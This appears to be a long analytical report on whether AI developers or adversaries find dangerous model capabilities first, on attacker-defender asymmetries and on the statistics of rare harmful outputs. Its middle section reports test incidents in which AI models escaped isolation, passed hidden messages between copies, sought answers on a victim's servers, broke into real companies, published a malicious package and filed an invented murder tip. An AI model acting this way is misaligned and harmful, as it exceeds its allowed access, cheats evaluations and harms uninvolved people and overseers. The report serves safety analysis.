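Anthropic discovered a dangerous ability in Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders had access to the model. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

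Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview by putting a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asking the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test suspected flaws. The team told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not report the same bug. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

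The testers looked for unknown flaws because a model might solve an exercise about a known one from memory, while an unknown flaw can't have appeared in its training data. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let a stranger crash a machine over the internet. The thousand attempts that produced this and several dozen other discoveries cost less than $20,000 in total. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

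Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues regularly test models on about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst failure a model can cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three at most, and only once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning.

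Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, later reviewed the public evidence because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the alarm about Mythos, but it doesn't change who discovered Mythos's ability first.

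Anthropic also had a large advantage in this case. Until it gave partners access, nobody outside the company could legitimately use the model, so Anthropic only had to test for abilities to find them first. Even so, it admitted that it found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It then initially gave access only to selected partners.

### Intrusions during the laboratories' own tests

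In 2026 several developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Most of the tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models, including one that it never intended to release, on 898 hacking tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way onto the internet through a program that supplied them with software packages. Copies of the models also used this program to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road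 ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in these messages were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some copies then looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One of its teams saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. OpenAI fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests. The models began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

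By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that it had done so earlier that week, largely with its own AI, and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the models were its own and that Hugging Face had already stopped them. The victim therefore recognised this ability before the developer did, although it didn't know whose model it was.

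OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found intrusions into three organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in a testing partner's setup had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after working out that the target was real.

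Anthropic reached two of the three organisations within a few days, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

| Event in a developer's test | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
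| Earliest of the three other Claude intrusions | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| OpenAI's models first reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | Late May by one team, 20 July as part of the wider incident | Up to eight weeks |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19 to 20 July 2026 | About nine days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Ten weeks |

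Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the last event. Anthropic had set Claude tasks on random websites, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. Claude filled in the page's form as an invented eyewitness. The email announcing the tip went to spam, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic found the tip in its logs.

OpenAI learned from these tests that its models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which Anthropic already knew it could do. But Anthropic had missed Claude's tendency to carry on despite strong signs that the target was real.

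Anthropic first described the intrusions as mainly operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning often stated that the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote and that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious.

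Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Google and Meta had similar incidents. Martin also notes that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Developers may therefore have seen this behaviour in their tests before criminals could produce it on a large scale. Attackers may also have been doing the same thing without anyone noticing, as happened at the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

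### Which kind of case is most common

The table leaves out the police tip because any language model can invent a story. It counts Anthropic's four intrusions as one case because they all came from the same partner's tests and the same sort of setup error.

| Ability or use | Release | First documented use | Who found or used it | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020 | Game players and other early users | Missed it, having tested arithmetic without written steps |
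| Better pictures with "Unreal Engine" | January 2021 | 2021 | Hobbyists | Missed it, as far as the public record shows |
| Face-swap pornography | 2015 (TensorFlow) | Late 2017 | A Reddit user | Researchers had published similar methods |
| Abusive cloned voices | 23 January 2023 | Within about a week | 4chan users | Advertised voice cloning |
| Espionage with Claude Code | February 2025 | Detected in September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Had tested hacking, but not seen a campaign like this |
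| Sexualised images from Grok | August 2025 | August 2025, then in large numbers from late December | A reporter, then X users | Advertised a "spicy" setting |
| Flaw-finding by Mythos Preview | April 2026, to partners | February to March 2026 | Anthropic's testers | Found it before release |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Main model never released | July 2026 | OpenAI's models in a test | Found it in its own test, after the victim had noticed |
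| Claude's intrusions during tests | Various | January 2026 | Claude models in tests | Found them in its own records, months later |

In four of the nine cases, the largest group, the ability was already known or advertised. Developers found the ability first in three cases and missed it in two. The order of these groups would change if Google's and Meta's intrusions each counted as a case where the developer came first, or if each of Anthropic's intrusions counted separately. But in every case with an adversarial user, the developer, or researchers in the field, already knew about the ability at least in outline.

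We can't tell from this list how often adversarial users find abilities before developers do, because these cases are famous for being harmful or surprising. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software run by a German research institute, tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 numbered groups, and few people could name any of them. Developers' discoveries also tend to go unnoticed when nothing goes wrong. A test that reveals a new ability before release may get one paragraph in a long technical document.

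Suppose that in one year developers are first to find 95 dangerous abilities and adversarial users are first to find five. If journalists write about five of the developers' discoveries and four of the users', a list of famous cases will make the two sides look almost equal, even though developers found 19 times as many. If criminals keep their discoveries secret, the list could be just as badly distorted in the other direction.

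A fair sample would start from all the major models released in a given year, including those that nobody is known to have misused. Researchers would decide in advance which abilities to look for, such as cloning a voice from a short recording or breaking into a network without help. For each model, they would record when the developer first noted each ability, when an ordinary user first showed it and when someone first misused it. They would also follow every model for the same length of time, perhaps a year, because otherwise the newest ones would look safer than they are.

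Developers would have to supply dated internal records, which they could make credible by publishing hashes in advance, as Anthropic did for the software flaws. The date of first misuse would be harder to establish. Anthropic needed two searches of its own records to find all four intrusions, and no such records exist for open-weight models.

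## Why can attackers put a new tool to use sooner than defenders?

Even if attackers and defenders learn of an AI capability on the same day, they may start using it months apart. A fraudster can try a new AI tool that evening, while a hospital's security team may need half a year to get permission. This difference in adoption would exist even if adversarial users never discovered anything before developers did. Attackers may adopt a tool sooner because they lose less if it fails and fewer people have to approve it. But criminals also have trouble adopting new tools, since they have little money to invest and can't trust their suppliers.

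### Technical problems and political problems

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, is about agentic defence, or letting AI agents protect a network by themselves. It opens with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems ...".

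Attackers mostly have questions about machines, such as whether they have an exploit for a particular flaw and how to avoid detection. They also find out quickly whether they have succeeded. An exploit either works or fails, and malware that gets in "calls home" to the attacker's server, as Martin explains in a summary of the post. An AI agent can use this feedback to try one approach after another without supervision.

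Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. If a company blocks a suspicious address and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack. Defenders also work on systems that people are using, so a patch can cut off staff who connect from home, and a new firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a botched defence that does the same, although they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

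Flake's maxim exaggerates the difference between attackers and defenders. A ransomware gang also has non-technical problems, because it has to recruit people, settle disputes and launder money. Attackers can also get false signs of success. In the espionage campaign that used Claude, the model's output included passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check it.

Some defensive problems are almost purely technical. When a software company looks for flaws in a copy of its own program, a crash is as clear a signal as a working exploit, and a mistake harms nobody. If Chismon is right about why defenders are slow, we would expect them to adopt AI quickly for finding flaws and slowly for anything that changes a live system. That fits what happened in 2026, when software makers released fixes at a record rate but their customers often took days or weeks to install them.

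### Five things that slow defenders down

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent that will disconnect infected computers from its network.

The first delay is approval. The head of security can't switch the agent on alone, because it could interrupt services that the managers of the wards, the laboratory and the pharmacy answer for. Each manager has a reason to ask for more tests, and none will get much credit for preventing an attack. A fraudster who works alone needs nobody's approval. Larger criminal and state groups do need some, and the spies who used Claude had people approve the main steps.

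The next delay is *procurement*. A public hospital usually has to invite bids, compare them and negotiate a contract, and by the time it signs, the supplier may have replaced the model that the hospital tested. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to check a supplier's security and privacy documents, where it stores data and which outside models it uses. This is sensible advice for a hospital that holds medical records, but following it takes time. A criminal can skip these steps by buying access with cryptocurrency or using a stolen key.

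*Liability* makes defenders more careful. If the agent disconnects a machine that is monitoring a patient, the hospital may have to pay compensation, and a regulator will ask who allowed it. A criminal is already breaking the law, so a faulty tool adds little to their legal risk.

The hospital also has to *integrate the agent with old systems*. Its scanner may run on an operating system that the agent doesn't support, and nobody may have an accurate list of what is connected to what. An expert quoted by SecurityWeek said that old infrastructure and slow patching still constrain most organisations on which a country depends, so their defences won't work at machine speed in practice. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. An attacker doesn't have to make a tool work with every machine in the hospital, because it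 may need to break into only one old machine.

The last problem is that defenders risk *breaking what works* when they install something new. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. After that, a hospital has good reason to hesitate before giving a new security product control of its network.

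### How often a tool can fail

A simple formula shows why attackers can accept tools that defenders would reject. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds, *G* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of a try. An attacker makes money when

*p* × *G* > *c*.

A defender also has to count the harm that the tool does by mistake. If *q* is the chance of an error and *L* is the loss it causes, the defender benefits only when

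*p* × *G* − *q* × *L* > *c*.

A hypothetical attacker's tool succeeds once in 10,000 tries, costs $0.001 a try and yields $50 when it works. On average, a million tries would cost $1,000 and bring in $5,000, even though 999,900 of them would fail.

Suppose a company receives a million legitimate messages a year and buys a filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of them. If each of the 1,000 blocked messages costs the company an average of $20 in missed orders and wasted time, the filter has to prevent more than $20,000 of fraud before it starts to pay for itself. So a filter that handles 99.9 per cent of legitimate mail correctly may not be worth buying, even though the attacker makes a profit with a tool that fails 99.99 per cent of the time.

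Real spammers have accepted far worse odds. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the response to spam from Storm, a large network of hijacked computers. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators. They altered some of the spam Storm was already sending so that its links led to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy it advertised. The copy showed an error message at checkout, so the "sales" in the study are attempts to buy.

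Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 348 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The attacker's tool in the invented example succeeds more than 1,000 times as often.

The 28 purchases would have been worth $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Pharmacies of this kind usually paid the spammer a commission of 40 to 50 per cent, so the spammer would have earned about $4 per million. Hiring someone to send a million spam emails cost a little under $80 at the time. A spammer who did that would have spent about $20 for each dollar earned, so by the formula nobody would have run the campaign.

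Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay the market price for sending spam. The owners of the hijacked computers unknowingly supplied the electricity and internet connections, so the operators mainly had to pay for programming. The researchers estimated that the whole network's pharmacy spam brought in about $7,000 a day. Storm also replaced and added machines by sending fake electronic postcards that infected the recipient's computer, which the researchers estimated could recruit 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

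So attackers can tolerate many failures, but only while each attempt is extremely cheap. Kanich and colleagues thought Storm's profits might be thin enough for a new defence to wipe them out. They also warned against applying their response rates to other campaigns, and 28 purchases are a small basis for any estimate.

The same arithmetic limits how spammers can use AI. In the university phishing trial described earlier, each AI-written email cost about 3 cents, or $30,000 for a million. At that price, a spammer sending individually written emails would need more than 7,000 times as many customers per email as Storm got to break even. If the spammer instead asks a model for a few hundred versions of one advertisement and sends each version many times, the writing costs almost nothing per email.

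Some attackers also have a large *q* × *L*. If a spy agency sets off an alarm, it may lose access that took months to get and reveal a zero-day it could have used elsewhere. So we should expect spies to be more cautious than spammers about letting an AI agent act alone.

### Start-ups without investors

The formula assumes that an attacker who finds a profitable tool can start using it. In *Silicon den* (2021), Anderson, Clayton and colleagues examined the obstacles to this by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the team compared running a malware gang to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The gang has to fund new products from its profits, after paying its members, whereas a legitimate start-up can raise money for an idea that won't earn anything for years. The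 gang also can't sell shares when it succeeds.

One reader of the blog replied that ordinary businesses usually started that way too until about 30 years ago, and that a gang can quickly rent new servers if the police seize its old ones. The reader is right about cheap tools, because a gang short of capital can still pay for a chatbot. But it can't train a leading model of its own or employ a research team for two years.

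Anderson and colleagues also devised the six-stage account of criminal growth that Hughes and colleagues borrowed. Storm's pharmacy spam illustrates the stages fairly well.

| Stage | What has to happen, or what gets in the way | Storm's pharmacy spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible | Email is almost free to send, and pharmacies pay commission |
| Barriers to entry | Criminals need skills or resources that few people have | Somebody had to write and maintain the software that controlled the network |
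| Pathways to scale | Criminals compete to turn an experiment into a business | Fake postcards infected more computers, which sent more spam |
| Bottlenecks | A scarce resource or a slow task limits growth | Hired senders were too expensive, so one team probably had to do everything |
| Weak defenders | Nobody stops the crime, or those who try can't | Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter |
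| Saturation | Criminals run short of victims or compete for the same ones | More than a third of the emails went to an address that Storm had already targeted |

A new tool helps only if it removes the obstacle holding the crime back. Suppose a gang fools ten people a week and has only enough bank accounts to receive ten stolen payments a week. An AI tool that lets it fool twenty people a week will not increase its income until it finds more accounts. According to Hughes and colleagues, the growth of many cybercrimes is limited by dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out. This helps explain why the Cambridge team found forum members using AI mostly for bulk schemes and routine tasks.

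Criminals also have less need to experiment because they can buy what they need. Early hackers wrote their own programs. Later ones sold programs to customers who could barely use them, then found that they could earn more by running the programs for those customers than by explaining them. Most cybercrime now relies on existing code, scripts and website templates. A criminal therefore has reason to adopt an AI tool only if it is more profitable than a script that already works, by enough to justify the trouble of switching.

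Legitimate companies struggle to adopt AI too. Hughes and colleagues mention an MIT study which found that 95 per cent of business attempts to adopt it failed, though critics have objected to the study's methods and to conflicts of interest. They also cite research showing that start-ups often have to spend heavily on adapting AI tools to their own work. Criminal start-ups also have to adapt these tools, and they have less money to do it.

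Finally, criminals can't take a dishonest supplier to court. The buyers who paid for WormGPT and never received access had nowhere to complain except a forum. Distrust evidently makes it harder for criminals to adopt a tool that a stranger is selling. Yet they have built an industry with programmers, managers and specialised suppliers despite what Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, calls intense levels of distrust. Lusthaus used nearly 250 interviews in 20 countries, along with court documents and forum archives, to study how criminals govern themselves without the law.

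### Advantages that only defenders have

A company can read the source code of its own products, which outsiders often can't. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* suggests that defenders use AI to check their code before they put it into service, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that was removed before release. But defenders don't have exclusive access to open-source code, and NCSC New Zealand expects people to use AI extensively to look for flaws in it. Even a company that keeps its own code secret usually builds on open-source components. Makers of firewalls, for example, found that their products contained the vulnerable version of PHP.

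Defenders can also get legal access to the best models. In July 2026, CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic was still keeping the most alarming version of Mythos in private testing and had released only Fable, a more limited model with safeguards, to the public. OpenAI's comparable model also had strong safeguards. Companies that Anthropic chose as testing partners could therefore use a model that criminals couldn't openly buy to look for flaws. Criminals can still use stolen accounts and open-weight models, so the defenders' advantage depends on how much worse those options are for the task.

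A third advantage is that defenders can share what they learn. A bank that recognises a fraudulent website can warn every other bank, while a gang that finds a profitable method has good reason to hide it from its rivals. Britain wants to build on this with Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ says he thinks the biggest challenge will be getting government and industry to share information in a form that others can trust and act on. Companies may not want to tell competitors or regulators that they have been hacked.

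### The 2024 forecast

In October 2024, Tang, Saade and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, predicted in *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* that AI would give defenders a significant advantage in the near term. They expected defenders to benefit most if they adopted AI early and used their "home field" advantage, meaning that they know and control the network an attacker has to explore. They also expected AI to make software "vastly more secure" by helping programmers find mistakes.

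The forecast drew on published research and on surveys and interviews with people in the security industry, many of whom sell defensive products. Google's charitable arm paid for the work. Tang and colleagues did acknowledge that AI was already helping attackers choose and study their targets, and they listed AI agents that carry out attacks among the dangers to watch.

They were right that defenders would find many more flaws. In one month of 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000. The predicted benefit also seemed to last for a while. By late September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still true on 3 November, although the NCSC expected it to change within months.

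Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using ready-made programs that let AI agents carry out a break-in. Security testers had originally built such programs to check their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The attackers ran these programs on cheap open-weight models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

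The two November announcements are compatible. In the first, officials compared the number of newly found flaws with the number that attackers exploited, and AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses would not change that comparison. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced attacks that the same people would have made by hand, so AI-assisted attacks could increase without an equal increase in total attacks. If criminals prefer ready-made tools, that would explain the timing, because the attackers waited until security testers had built a convenient one. The attackers don't seem to have been quicker than those testers.

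Officials' views about whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more have shifted since 2024. By July 2026, Futurescot reported, the NCSC was warning that the most advanced AI could tip the balance towards attackers. Two months later, Chismon explained why he thought the balance already favoured them. On 1 December the agency told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

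Tang and colleagues didn't define the near term or say how they would measure an advantage, so their forecast is hard to judge overall. It held up better for finding flaws than for protecting the organisations that have to install the fixes. If both sides end up with equally good tools for finding flaws, other things will decide who has the advantage. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests these could include niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and help from insiders.

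### Which delays are worth keeping

According to Martin, Chismon suggests that defenders start using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports for a human analyst, without waiting for it to be perfect. He would judge each kind of automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

The hospital could use these tests to cut much of the approval delay. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop by mistake inconveniences one person, and a technician can reconnect it in a minute. Managers could approve that kind of action once, in advance, so the agent could do it at night without waking anyone. Disconnecting an intensive-care monitor fails the tests for impact and criticality, so a person should still make that decision.

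The hospital could also shorten procurement without much more risk, for example by checking a supplier thoroughly once instead of repeating the whole process for every new version. Old systems are a harder problem because replacing them costs money. Until it replaces them, the hospital can take them off the public internet, which fits the NCSC's December advice to expose fewer systems and install fixes within hours.

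Liability and the fear of breaking things protect the hospital, or at least its patients. Making errors rarer or less harmful (reducing *q* or *L* in the formula) is better than signing a contract that moves the blame to a supplier, because the contract does not keep the monitor running. The hospital can test an update on a few unimportant computers first and make sure it can undo the change. After its faulty update, CrowdStrike said it would release similar updates in stages and give customers more control over when they received them.

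Even a delay meant to prevent harm can last too long. Suppose a hospital needs ten days to test an update, and installing it untested carries a 2 per cent chance of a failure costing $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. If the chance of a $1 million attack during the wait is 0.1 per cent a day, the expected loss from waiting is about $10,000, and the hospital should test. If faster attackers raise that chance to 0.5 per cent a day, the expected loss from waiting rises to about $50,000, and the hospital should install the update at once or find a way to test it within four days.

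Chismon says that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, so organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way". MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) supports this advice with an older example. WannaCry, a ransomware program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread between computers without human help or AI and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry used, and WannaCry could not use that flaw to enter computers that had the fix installed.

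## How does the number of people trying affect who finds a capability first?

A few dozen people may test a new model for two months before millions of users, some of them adversarial, get access to it. If finding a capability only took enough tries, the public would find almost every rare one before the developer did, but a million users are not equivalent to a million testers.

### Rare behaviour and large numbers

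Suppose a model shows some behaviour in response to a fraction *p* of queries. A single query fails to show it with probability 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the probability *p* that a query produces a behaviour is one in a million, a developer that tries 10,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Users who send 100 million queries after release will see it about 100 times. The expected number of sightings is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) offers this calculation as a first approximation, because it leaves out users who adapt to the model's answers. To discover the capability, a user who sees the behaviour must also recognise what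 the model has done.

Testers who see nothing in *n* tries can still set an upper limit on *p*. They would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing nothing if (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tries without a sighting, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000, and that rate would mean 30,000 occurrences in 100 million queries. To rule out a rate of one in a million, they would need three million tries without a sighting.

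The rule of three works for a behaviour that testers know to look for. For behaviours nobody has thought of, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. If testers try 10,000 inputs and see 50 kinds of behaviour once each, the chance that the next input shows a new kind is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. If no behaviour so far was harmful, a harmful one would have to be a new kind, so the chance of seeing one on the next input should be no higher than that. But this assumes that the next input comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, and an adversary's input probably won't.

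### A race between testers and adversaries

Two groups of searchers are easier to compare by their weekly rates of discovery. If a group discovers a capability at a constant rate of *r* per week, its chance of finding it within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

Suppose a developer's testers have a combined rate of finding a capability of 0.1 a week, and eight weeks before release. Their chance of finding it in that time is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 per cent. Adversaries have a combined rate of 0.5 a week but can't use the model until its release. If the testers miss the capability, the adversaries find it two weeks after release on average.

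| Case | Chance that testers find it before release | Adversaries' average time after release, if testers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 55% | 2 weeks |
| Twice as many testers, or tools that double their rate | 80% | 2 weeks |
| Sixteen weeks of testing | 80% | 2 weeks |
| Twice as many testers for sixteen weeks | 96% | 2 weeks |
| Ten times as many adversaries | 55% | 1.4 days |

The number of adversaries affects how long the developer has to catch up after release, but not whether the testers succeed before it. If the testers continue at the same rate after release, they will beat the adversaries to one in six of the capabilities they had missed, which raises their overall chance of being first to 63 per cent. With ten times as many adversaries, that chance rises only to 56 per cent.

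A model may also have several dangerous capabilities, and an adversary may need only one that the testers missed. If the model has ten that are equally hard to find, the testers in the starting case find five or six on average, but their chance of finding all ten is only 0.3 per cent.

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, described the same problem in software. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds 10,000, and so has a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but 10 million hours is only a hundredth of a billion.

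Anderson also suggested ways around this problem. For example, one fix may remove a whole class of bugs, so the defender doesn't need to find each one. Similarly, if a filter reliably blocked all of a model's answers about making nerve gas, it wouldn't matter which wording the attacker had found.

### Why twice the testers don't find twice as much

Doubling the number of testers helps much less if some capabilities are easy to find and others are very hard. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and the testers discover each easy one at a rate of 1 a week and each hard one at a rate of 0.01 a week. In eight weeks they would find nearly all the easy ones and 8 per cent of the hard ones, or 54 per cent of the total. Twice as many testers would find 57 per cent.

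Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed tests of almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding each additional bug in the same time took about twice as many machines. These results come from rescaling recorded times, which assumes that extra machines share the work perfectly, so the number of machines needed in practice is probably higher.

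They imagine Google going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finding five new critical bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker using the same method would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in the same time. So a defender who searches thoroughly first can greatly increase the number of machines an attacker needs, at least if both use the same method.

An attacker who uses a different method may easily find different bugs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that twelve different fuzzing tools running for a month should find more good bugs than one tool running for a year. If this also holds for AI models, the public's advantage over a testing team may come more from the variety of things people try than from the number of tries.

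### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so one user can get many different answers by repeating a question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it answered 74 per cent of the questions harmfully at least once. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent.

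Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors alone would make 63 per cent of the questions appear to have produced a harmful answer. For Olmo, the figure was 18 per cent, so the judge probably made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Rewording a question could do far more than repeating it to get a harmful answer. In one example, a question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases, and the most effective had a 19 per cent chance. For an even chance of a harmful answer, somebody would need about 750,000 tries with the original question but only about four with that paraphrase. A large public will use many wordings without anyone planning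 it.

Repeated tries also help models with harder tasks, such as mathematics and programming. On a single problem with a 10 per cent success rate, 100 independent tries almost guarantee success. The average success rate over many problems grows more slowly, because the model soon solves the easy problems and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a pattern that researchers have found for both mathematics and jailbreaks, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of tries. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, for example, an average success rate of 10 per cent on the first try would become 79 per cent after 100.

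Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used a small number of tries to predict success over a much larger number. They estimated how the difficulty of the problems varied and used most of their tries on the hardest ones. Their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real tries per problem than predictions made by extending a power law. But they assumed that every try starts afresh, so their method doesn't cover a user who reads a refusal and changes tactics.

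### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not shown

A developer can't run billions of tests before release, but it may be able to estimate what they would show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer. A model may refuse all 1,000 queries on the first try, yet one query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and another once in a million.

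The researchers then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities to larger sets of queries. If *p* is the probability for the worst query in a set, the method assumes that each tenfold increase in set size multiplies −ln *p* by about the same factor. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, the worst query in 100,000 will have a *p* of about 1.7 per cent.

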